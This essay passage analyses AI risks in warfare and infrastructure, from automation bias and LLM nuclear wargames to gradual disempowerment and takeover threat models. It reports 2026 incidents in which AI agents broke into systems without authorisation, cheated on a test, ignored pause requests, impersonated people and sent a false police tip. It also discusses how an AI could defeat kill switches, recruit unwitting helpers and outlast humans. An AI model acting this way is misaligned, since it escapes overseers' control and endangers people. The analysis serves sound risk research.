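Forethought's researchers want armies to buy AI from several suppliers and to make sure no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would be valuable against a human plot, but they offer less protection if Cotra is right that AIs with similar training might cooperate, because systems from different suppliers could then fail together.

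A more direct safeguard would be a switch that turned the robots off. Greenblatt explains that one is difficult to build because engineers would want to seal it off from the robots' AI to prevent tampering, but people must be able to trigger it from a distance with a signal the AI can't block. Alexander adds that a future AI might break the codes protecting the switch, and that people have to win every time while the AI only has to win once. That last point is true of a complete and permanent takeover, but smaller failed attempts would give people a chance to take back some of the authority they had granted.

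Alexander concludes that the safe course is to pause AI development until people know how to make an AI that doesn't want to harm them. Greenblatt would like a long pause at about the level where AI could run an AI company, so that people could study such systems and use them for safety work. Stix and colleagues expect to live with the vulnerability and want to prevent anything from triggering it through testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can do, and emergency plans.

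A determined ruler could abolish many of these protections. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that some, such as independent oversight and limits built into the technology, are hard for one person to remove, and that leaders may never consider seizing power if they have no easy opportunity. They also argue that even powerful people should support strict rules while they don't know who will end up in control. That argument is much weaker once one company or government is clearly ahead.

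## Disasters that need integration but no AI takeover

Cotra, Greenblatt and Forethought's researchers worry that an AI or a human plotter might use the authority given to AI to seize power. Other writers worry about giving AI authority even if no one tries to seize power. Some of them think a military that relies on AI could get into a war by accident, because the AI is wrong or because events move too quickly for anyone to stop them. Others expect companies and states to stop looking after ordinary people once those people's work is no longer needed.

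### A chatbot's answer in the standard format

Automation bias is the tendency to accept claims from a machine that people would question if they came from a colleague. For example, a driver might follow the satnav down a farm track. Trusting the machine is often sensible, because it is usually right and checking takes time. But people get less practice at doubting a machine as it becomes more reliable.

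Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, sometimes with advice from an AI. Those who knew nothing about AI were slightly wary of it, while those who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much. A military that gives chatbots to everyone at once will have many users who know only a little about AI.

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it.

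The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report, found out where it had come from and stopped the operation. CNN could not learn what the misidentified cargo was, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026).

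This AI could only advise, which is the lowest level of authority, but its mistake nearly caused an armed boarding. Commanders might have been wary of a chatbot's answer, but this one was in the standard format and looked like any other report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no joint guidelines for catching them.

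One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is a guess about how China would have responded, and an earlier case gives some reason to doubt it. In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, inspectors found nothing, and the affair ended in angry diplomatic protests. But nobody boarded the Yinhe by force, and the United States wasn't at war with Iran. The case also shows that people can produce false intelligence without AI, though a chatbot lets one analyst produce it much faster.

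### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation anonymously described its findings in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

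The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. By 2017 builders had apparently walled it off, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that didn't connect to the main targeting database. The site's old military classification therefore went into Maven, the Palantir software that combines intelligence for American commanders, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Preparing target lists used to take staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

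The officials said that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on the AI in Maven. The staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the newspaper that this had already caught some anomalies.

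Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut a safeguard unrelated to AI, the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, by roughly 90 percent. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

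Shanahan's criticism and the officials' account are compatible. The error had been in the records for years before Maven used them, and human planners have made similar ones. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA used old maps to locate a different building. Someone with several hours to review the Minab file might have looked at a recent photograph, but might not have. AI contributed by making it possible to approve targets at that speed, and by leading staff to believe that the targets had already been checked.

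It is hard to say how much each failure mattered, because the full report remains secret. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Hegseth planned to delay it until after the midterm elections at the earliest.

### Flash war

Commanders in the Chinese ship case had time to find the mistake. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre considers what would happen if commanders didn't have that time. He calls the result a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than any trader could follow. American share prices fell by about 9 percent that day and recovered most of the loss within minutes.

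A flash war might begin with two navies' unmanned boats in a disputed strait. One boat turns sharply to avoid a fishing vessel, and the other side's software classifies the turn as an attack run and fires. The first side's boats return fire, and their missile batteries join in. Each machine has followed its instructions, but neither side could have tested its software against the other's, because both keep theirs secret. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but no outside body can halt a battle in the same way, so the two sides would have to agree on limits beforehand or build them into their own weapons.

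A flash war requires machines to have more authority than an error like the one over the Chinese ship does. They must be able to fire unless a person intervenes, or fire too quickly for anyone to intervene. The fighting also has to spread. Two governments that lost a few unmanned boats could still decide that the fighting had been an accident. Escalation is more likely if the first exchange kills people, or if each government believes that waiting would let the other destroy its forces.

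*Algorithmic Stability*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is sceptical of such stories, which it says come from literature reviews and illustrative games and remain untested. It argues that better information may calm a crisis by reducing uncertainty. It adds that wars are so rare that software trained on the past would seldom predict one, and that senior leaders are unlikely to leave every decision to an algorithm.

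These are fair points about software that advises a president. They apply less to software that defends a ship, which has to decide whether an approaching object is a threat. It could start a war by getting that decision wrong, even if it isn't used to predict wars.

### When a person still gives the nuclear order

A missile launched from Russia would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast would take less. Once the military had detected the launch and judged the warning genuine, a president might have ten minutes or less to decide. AI could help read the sensors, assess the enemy's intentions or draft the options officers present. In each case a person would still give the order, but would rely on what the AI had produced.

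In September 1983, a Soviet warning system detected what appeared to be five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. A good AI might have recognised the reflection and spared Petrov the decision, but a bad one might have given him a plausible-sounding reason why an enemy would start with only five missiles.

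Warning systems guard against such errors by comparing different kinds of sensor, such as satellites that detect a rocket's heat and radars that track the missile. The comparison works because a cloud that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. Imagine that each gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day with probability

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

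which is about once in 2,700 years. Now let one AI interpret both sets of data, so that on a tenth of the days when it misreads the satellites it misreads the radar too. The probability becomes

0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or about once in 27 years. The figures are invented, but they show how adding AI could make a warning system less safe even if each part performed as well as before.

In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either statement.

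These promises are useful because they rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but outsiders cannot inspect how a country keeps them. The agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so an AI could select everything the president sees without violating it. The 2022 undertaking also covers the information behind that decision, though an officer who approves an AI's assessment in thirty seconds is arguably still "involved".

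AI Frontiers may well be right that no leader would surrender the launch decision to a machine, but that doesn't address this problem. RAND concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but it would still be a global catastrophe.

### Crisis games with AI players

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so researchers study the possibility with simulated crises. Language models can now play the leaders, which makes it easy to run many games.

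An early example is the 2024 Stanford study by Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model played eight fictional nations, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The researchers ran each combination of five models and three starting situations (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack) ten times. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some games they used nuclear weapons. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a policy brief on the study, notes that the model with the worst results was the only one its developers had not trained on human feedback, a technique for making models follow human instructions and preferences.

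Elbaum and Panter (2025) later showed, in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, how much such results depend on the set-up. They repeated the neutral version with one small model, which averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per nation in each game, or roughly two nuclear actions in every three eight-nation games. When they asked the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent.

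Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their evidence for this is thin, since they tested one model in one game and didn't measure whether the calmer nations still achieved their aims. Their result is also worrying, because if fewer than 50 words can make a model much more cautious, a staff officer's careless wording might make it much less cautious.

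*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a King's College London study released that February, is the most detailed of these experiments. It had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent an accident, and told only the side whose action had changed.

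At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened strategic strikes, meaning attacks on the enemy's homeland. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated a quarter of the time.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
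|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, always through a simulated accident |

The percentages are less precise than they look. Each model played a leader only 14 times, so Gemini's 7 percent is a single game.

The effect of deadlines may be the most useful finding. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other two models. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75 percent of its matches. Tests without deadlines would have made it look very cautious, but real nuclear decisions have very short deadlines. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

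The rules of the game also encouraged aggression. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and the larger the difference between the two actions, the more it gained. Nuclear attacks damaged both sides' forces, but neither leader had voters or family in the target cities. However, the three models behaved very differently under identical rules, so the rules can't be the whole explanation.

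### What the simulations can and cannot show

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, published in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, that games between language models provide evidence about language models, not people. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, because strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about how to back down, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on those texts will tend to reason in the same way.

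That explains the models' behaviour but does not make it safe, because armed forces buy models that learned from much the same texts. The simulations can show what kind of advice a model might give and how easily a change of wording alters it. They cannot show the probability of a war, which depends on how leaders would treat the advice. They also become outdated quickly, and the makers of all three models Payne used have since released newer ones.

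In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues (2024) gave 107 national security experts and simulated teams of language models the same fictional US-China crisis. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario.

The CSIS study had only human players. In 2023, 29 people, each with at least ten years of national security experience, played through a crisis between two invented nuclear states. Only one of the two groups knew how much AI the rival state used. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60 percent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomatic and economic measures, and nobody relied on military action alone.

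CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But the experiment had too few players to detect anything but a large difference, and they had no AI adviser, so it couldn't measure automation bias. A better test would give experienced officers an AI adviser that was sometimes badly wrong and record how often they noticed. Without such tests at realistic speed, the Chinese ship and the Minab school are better evidence about human reliance on AI than any of these games.

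### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues describe a much slower disaster in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI tried to take power and AI progress had no sudden jumps. Companies and governments would replace people with AI one task at a time, for ordinary reasons such as cost.

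Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people partly because of voting and the law, but also because they depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Companies need staff and customers, and governments need taxpayers as well as soldiers. Forethought's researchers make a similar point about dictators. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence keeps institutions roughly in line with human interests even when formal controls are weak, and that AI would remove it.

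The effect on a state's finances is easy to illustrate. Say that a government spends £60,000 on a child's education, and that this raises the child's later earnings by £5,000 a year for 40 years. If it takes 30 percent in tax, it gets back

£5,000 × 0.30 × 40 = £60,000,

so the education pays for itself. If AI can do most of the work that the child would have done, education might raise earnings by only £500 a year, and the government would get back £6,000. It might still run schools out of kindness or because voters insist, but it would no longer have a financial reason to. In the United States today, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of federal revenue. A government that lived mainly on taxes from a few AI companies would have more reason to please those companies.

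Kulveit and colleagues compare states that rely on AI instead of their citizens' work with states that live on oil revenue. Governments funded by oil often provide for their citizens but have less need to bargain with them. Unlike a coup, gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone seeking power or planning it, as the state loses one reason after another to take account of its people.

The paper applies the same reasoning to culture, where AI systems might come to produce most stories, news and companionship. It also argues that the economy, the state and culture usually correct one another, as when voters make the government restrain companies. If people lost influence over all three at once, each would become less able to correct the others. Rich AI companies could shape laws that let AI take over more work.

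On this view, back offices therefore matter more than weapons. Companies and ministries use them to handle payroll, purchasing, tax, benefits and licences, and many people earn their wages there. An international ban on AI weapons would not affect any of this.

Keeping a person in charge wouldn't help much either. If an office replaced 100 clerks with an AI and one supervisor, a human could still approve every decision, but 99 people would have lost their wages and their ability to strike, and the government would have lost the income tax they paid.

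This differs from MIRI's prediction that people will willingly hand over control to an AI that has its own aims and benefits from the handover. In Kulveit's account there may be no winner, and companies may go on competing in ways that serve fewer and fewer people.

### Would people let it happen?

AI might strengthen people if it reliably did what its users wanted, since each citizen could then have an AI lawyer, accountant and lobbyist. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each AI obedient doesn't solve the problem, because a company's AI would obey the company, and the company has to keep up with its competitors. An owner who kept human staff out of loyalty might lose the business to one who didn't. Most people also own few shares and little land, so they couldn't replace their wages with income from AI.

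Another objection is that governments already support people whose work they don't need, most clearly pensioners, whom politicians are afraid to annoy. But most pensioners worked and paid taxes for decades, and today's workers support them partly because they expect pensions of their own. Norway is better evidence for the optimists, because it has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy that looks after its people. It was a democracy before it found the oil, which suggests that countries could protect themselves by strengthening their institutions before AI becomes a major source of income. Still, Norway has always needed Norwegians to run its hospitals and defend its borders, and no country has yet had a population whose work it could do without.

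The theory of gradual disempowerment needs AI and robots to do nearly all work, including physical work. If AI did 95 percent of the work, the people who did the remaining 5 percent might become more valuable, because everything else would depend on them. Hospital porters or electricians could then bargain harder than they do now. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that organisations adopt technology slowly, which would delay near-complete replacement for a long time. This is a weaker objection to gradual disempowerment than to predictions of a sudden takeover, because gradual disempowerment can happen slowly.

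If the machines obey their owners, the result may more likely be an oligarchy than the disempowerment of humanity as a whole, but that would still be bad for everyone except the owners. Kulveit and colleagues add that competition might force even the owners to keep making choices they dislike.

The theory's greatest weakness is that slow change is hard to distinguish from ordinary economic trouble. For example, wages can fall as a share of national income for many reasons. The paper proposes tracking how much the economy and government rely on people, which would at least help test the theory. It also acknowledges that nobody yet has a convincing plan for preventing the outcome.

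### What the two views imply for the precondition

An army has to use AI before its own AI can mislead it, so integration does look necessary for most wars of this kind. But the integration can be slight. The chatbot in the Chinese ship case controlled nothing, and CNN's sources didn't know whether it was a government system or a commercial product. A promise to keep AI from launching weapons would not have prevented that mistake.

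One country's restraint doesn't protect it from another country's error. If China kept AI out of its warning systems and the United States did not, a false American alarm could still start a war that destroyed both countries.

In gradual disempowerment, the spread of AI through institutions is the disaster itself, not just a precondition for it. But the integration that matters is in payroll departments and tax offices, and it could happen with almost no AI in the armed forces. In the notation used earlier, P(C | not I) would be close to zero if C meant only this kind of catastrophe.

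That is little reassurance, because the slogan also implies that institutions will hold back. A general who declines to automate nuclear warning can point to an obvious danger, but a finance director who declines to automate invoices has to explain the extra cost to shareholders, and the benefit to society of keeping one more clerk employed is too small to notice.

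## Whether access to computers gives power over the physical world

Gradual disempowerment requires many people, such as finance directors, to cooperate. An AI that nobody had connected to anything would have to break into computers and then use that access to exert physical force. Events in 2026 provided a lot of evidence about AI break-ins. There is less evidence about turning access into physical force, and most of it comes from attacks in which people did the hacking.

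### What AI agents broke into in 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to work offline, most of them separately, on a very hard hacking test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that they got online, left messages for one another and divided up the work. In early July their activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and cut off their access, but they were back within days. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

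Some agents stopped working on their own problems and started collecting passwords and access that might help the group. Shulman expects an ambitious AI to do the same on a larger scale, but these agents were still trying to get a good test score. Most had already got the right answers by cheating, and kept going because they misunderstood how OpenAI was grading them. They also got in one another's way, and some ignored requests to pause. All of them ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by ending the test.

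The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real software project and posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately left the internet open and switched off some safety filters, so the figures don't show how often these models would misbehave in ordinary use. But it acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. Access can also outlast the agent that obtained it, since some later agents found and used accounts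 that an earlier one had left behind.

The cases in Anthropic's October report were milder. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) describes how a Claude model, meant to try out example tasks on random web pages, told the police it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that in another case Claude obtained for free public data that people normally pay for. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, because the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company didn't notice the police tip, sent in July, until 28 September. Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports that Anthropic said the impact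 was limited but that the same behaviour could do far more damage in stronger models.

These incidents show that AI agents can take access nobody granted them, without being told to. They are not evidence of lasting control. Anthropic wrote that in three earlier cases Claude had neither copied itself out nor deliberately tried to escape its test environment, and nobody has reported that the OpenAI or AISI agents kept a copy of themselves running beyond their developers' reach. None of these agents moved any physical objects.

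### From networks to machinery

People have used software to break machines for years. Around 2009 the Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control system had no internet connection, so keeping equipment offline does not fully protect it. But the attackers needed detailed knowledge of that one plant and a way to get their software inside, and they reportedly rehearsed on real centrifuges. Iran replaced the broken machines and continued enriching uranium.

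In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, after spending months inside the power companies' networks. Ukraine blamed Russia. Engineers drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours.

Manual operation has limited the damage in America too. According to Hammer's survey of official records, *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, no cyberattack has blacked out the US grid or delivered contaminated water to an American tap. When hackers got into a controller at a Pennsylvania pumping station in 2023, the staff unplugged it and ran the station by hand. Two months later, a hack in Texas made a water tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. However, utilities install remote controls partly so that two people can run a plant that once needed six, and a smaller crew can do less by hand in an emergency.

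The length of a blackout depends mostly on whether the attackers turn equipment off or break it. Imagine a country with 5,000 substations and 500 crews, each of which needs three hours to drive to a substation and switch it back on. If hackers turned off every substation, restoring them all would take

5,000 ÷ 500 × 3 = 30 hours.

Now imagine that the hackers destroyed the main transformer at one substation in ten, and that the country could buy 200 replacements a year. Replacing them would take

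500 ÷ 200 = 2.5 years.

The figures are invented, but manufacturers build large transformers to order and often take more than a year to deliver one. When the equipment survives, experience supports the more hopeful calculation. In April 2025 a fault unrelated to hacking blacked out almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and engineers restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning.

A cyberattack would therefore have to break a great deal of equipment in many places to cause a global catastrophe. The attack on Natanz targeted one plant and took skilled people a long time to prepare. AI might matter most in preparing attacks, because thousands of copies could work on thousands of attacks at once. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes a test by the security company Frenos. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans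 for attacking water and power systems about nine times in ten, and the best open-weight model, which anybody can download, did so 36 percent of the time. But Frenos gave the models information about their targets and ran the test in simulation, and some plans skipped essential steps or assumed access that the attacker didn't have. In a real attempt on a Mexican water utility in January, hackers used Claude to find the monitoring screens but failed to reach the controls.

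Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, consider hacking a more likely route to catastrophe than robot weapons. They compare a rogue tank to an industrial accident because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas hacking software can copy itself and keep operating. They expect armed forces to build autonomous hacking agents because threatening an enemy's electricity and water supplies is an effective way to coerce it. Smaller states might also want an agent that would retaliate even if their leaders were dead. When they wrote, there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such a fully autonomous agent, and they thought AI was weakest at the last stage of an attack, carrying out the mission without human direction.

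But software also depends on supplies of chips and electricity. An AI that blacked out every grid would soon shut itself down, since the backup generators at data centres usually hold fuel for a few days at most. Dubber and Lazar also set a lower bar for catastrophe than a threat to a large part of humanity. Their scale starts at the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people.

This scenario complicates both sides of the argument about integration. The agent would break into power companies that had not given it access, but only after an army had built it for that purpose and released it. A policy of keeping AI away from weapons would prevent this only if the government counted hacking software as a weapon.

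### What the warnings of autumn 2026 describe

The official warnings at the end of 2026 mostly concerned people using AI to attack, not AI acting for itself. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency as saying that attackers had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but were exploiting no new weaknesses and had tools that gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. The agency's tone was more urgent the following month, when its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the progress of the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

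The NCSC worries about physical systems mainly because they are old. In its annual report, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, it points to energy systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet, and predicts repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states. Old equipment can be hard to patch, so an attacker who knows about a flaw may be able to use it in many places. That makes a simultaneous attack more feasible, though it doesn't make the damage permanent.

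On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October, with limited human involvement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* describes the hackers probing systems and stealing data. Hackers often break in the same way whether they intend theft or sabotage, so a theft is some evidence that sabotage was possible. But a hacker who can copy an electricity company's emails may not be able to operate its switches.

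Specialists in industrial security are worried, but they do not expect a machine uprising. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis, quotes Robert Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, as saying the threat is less bad than people like to imagine but worse than most realise. The security company Orange Cyberdefense tracked about 7,500 cases of online extortion in the first nine months of 2026 and found no fully automated, AI-run attack among the incidents it analysed.

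Disabling systems is also much easier than controlling them. An AI that disabled a country's power stations would weaken that country's army but would not gain an army itself, and as Steckler argues, most American weapons are offline, guarded and useless without a crew. This is a strong objection to the idea that an AI could gain an army by hacking, at least until armies buy many more weapons that need no crew. The objection is weaker if the AI works through a human ally, because the ally would supply the troops and the AI would only have to weaken the other side.

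### People as hands

Somebody who controls information can direct people without hiring them. According to Hindustan Times, the recent intrusions in the United States reached the FBI database that police forces use to share warrants, and officials suspect that hackers linked to China used an AI tool. China denies involvement. There is no sign that the intruders changed any records, but an officer who sees a warrant on the screen will normally arrest the person it names. Claude's false murder tip had no effect because it arrived through a public form, where the people reading it expect false tips. A false entry in a trusted database would be more dangerous, as the Chinese ship case showed by accident.

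Hiring people under false pretences also works, at least for human organisers. In September 2020 Facebook disclosed that people linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, which specialised in online influence campaigns, were behind Peace Data, a supposedly independent news site. Its fictitious editors had hired real freelance journalists, who didn't know whom they were working for. Humans ran this operation, but it is good evidence that respectable-looking employers can hide who they are, and an AI could pay wages and send emails just as easily. Work that needs premises would be harder to arrange, because somebody has to sign the lease and open the door, so the AI might first need a human accomplice.

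Paid strangers will also commit violence. In March 2024 several men burned a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine, after the Russian mercenary group Wagner recruited their ringleader over a messaging app. The police caught the men and a British court jailed them, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

The evidence about AI as an employer is weak so far. The Mythos agent in AISI's test invented several people but still failed to persuade a software maintainer, though maintainers are unusually suspicious of strangers' code. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, a Claude model ran the office vending machines. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* reports that people willingly did all its physical work, but that staff repeatedly tricked it out of money. Later models are much more capable, but the experiment shows that people can exploit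 an AI that relies on them.

Secrecy limits how much an AI could do through helpers. Suppose that each helper has a 1 percent chance of exposing the project, by going to the police or by making a careless mistake, and that these chances are independent. The chance that somebody exposes it is

with 10 helpers, 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent;

with 300 helpers, 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

An AI could improve these odds by giving each person a harmless-looking piece of the work, so that nobody knew enough to expose the rest. This suits small jobs, such as moving a parcel or renting a room, much better than it suits a weapons factory, which needs many people in the same building who can see what it makes. Human helpers are therefore most worrying where a few of them are enough to cause a catastrophe, as in the biological scenarios that frightened RAND's experts.

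### Machines that could replace human labour

An AI that meant to outlast humanity could not rely on human helpers, which is why RAND listed survival without maintainers among its requirements. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) considers machines that might replace those helpers. People already use millions of robots, including self-driving cars, drones and household machines. If many of them shared one weakness, a skilled attacker or a rogue AI might take them over at the same time. In the paper's worst scenario, hijacked vehicles and drones attack a port area in California where a million people live or work.

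An AI could do harm with hijacked robots even if no government had armed them. The robots would belong to families, farmers and delivery companies, so a ban on military AI wouldn't cover them. RAND's researchers favour specialised robots over general-purpose ones, compulsory security standards, and a ban on the most dangerous combinations of abilities. A hijacked lawnmower can do limited damage, but a robot that can walk, open doors and use tools could do most of what a burglar can. The researchers are considering future AI that is as capable as people at any intellectual task, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about when it will arrive.

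Existing robots could cause a disaster in a city but could not keep an AI running afterwards. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories at the end of 2024. Most are arms fixed to the floor that repeat one programmed movement, and they would be no help with a burst pipe on the other side of town. Humanoid robots are meant to be more versatile, but the research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped only about 13,000 of them in 2025. If yearly output doubled every year from then on, it would reach

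13,000 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 13 million

in 2035, or in 2030 if it doubled every six months. The total isn't beyond industry, since factories already make about 90 million motor vehicles a year. It would take buyers, though, and they will want robots that can do a useful day's work.

It is easier to see where a surviving AI would get its electricity than where it would get repairs. A 100-megawatt solar farm produces about 25 megawatts averaged over the year. With cooling and the rest of the server included, an H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so with enough batteries the farm could power around 18,000 of them. At Karnofsky's estimate of the computing a human-level AI needs, each chip could run about 20 copies, which makes

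18,000 × 20 = 360,000 copies.

Solar panels can last for 25 years or more. Chips, batteries and cooling pumps fail sooner, and replacing a chip depends on thousands of specialised companies in one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has run factories where robots build other robots without supervision for weeks at a time, but people still deliver the parts and repair the building.

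Some people think a small number of robots would be enough, because an AI could scavenge an abandoned civilisation for spare parts. It could also make chips by slow, simple methods that no company would consider, since it wouldn't be competing on price. Sceptics answer that robots built from salvaged car parts would be clumsier than the robots that built them, which would be wearing out in the meantime. Nobody has tried it, so a cautious AI would have good reason to wait while people build robots for it, as Alexander expects, rather than risk its existence. In that case, seizing access to computers would by itself be a poor way to cause human extinction for years to come. Takeover might be possible sooner, because an AI that ruled over people could make them do its maintenance.

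### What would settle the question

The incidents of 2026 were accidents, and in most of them nobody was looking for the agents at first. A more informative test would put AI agents in a sealed copy of a large company's network, warn the defenders, and record how long the agents kept their access while the defenders tried to remove them. The OpenAI agents' return after the July clean-up suggests agents might do well in such a test, but OpenAI's security team didn't yet understand what it was dealing with. A confirmed case of an AI running for months on computers that its developer could neither find nor switch off would be far stronger evidence for Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" scenario than another break-in.

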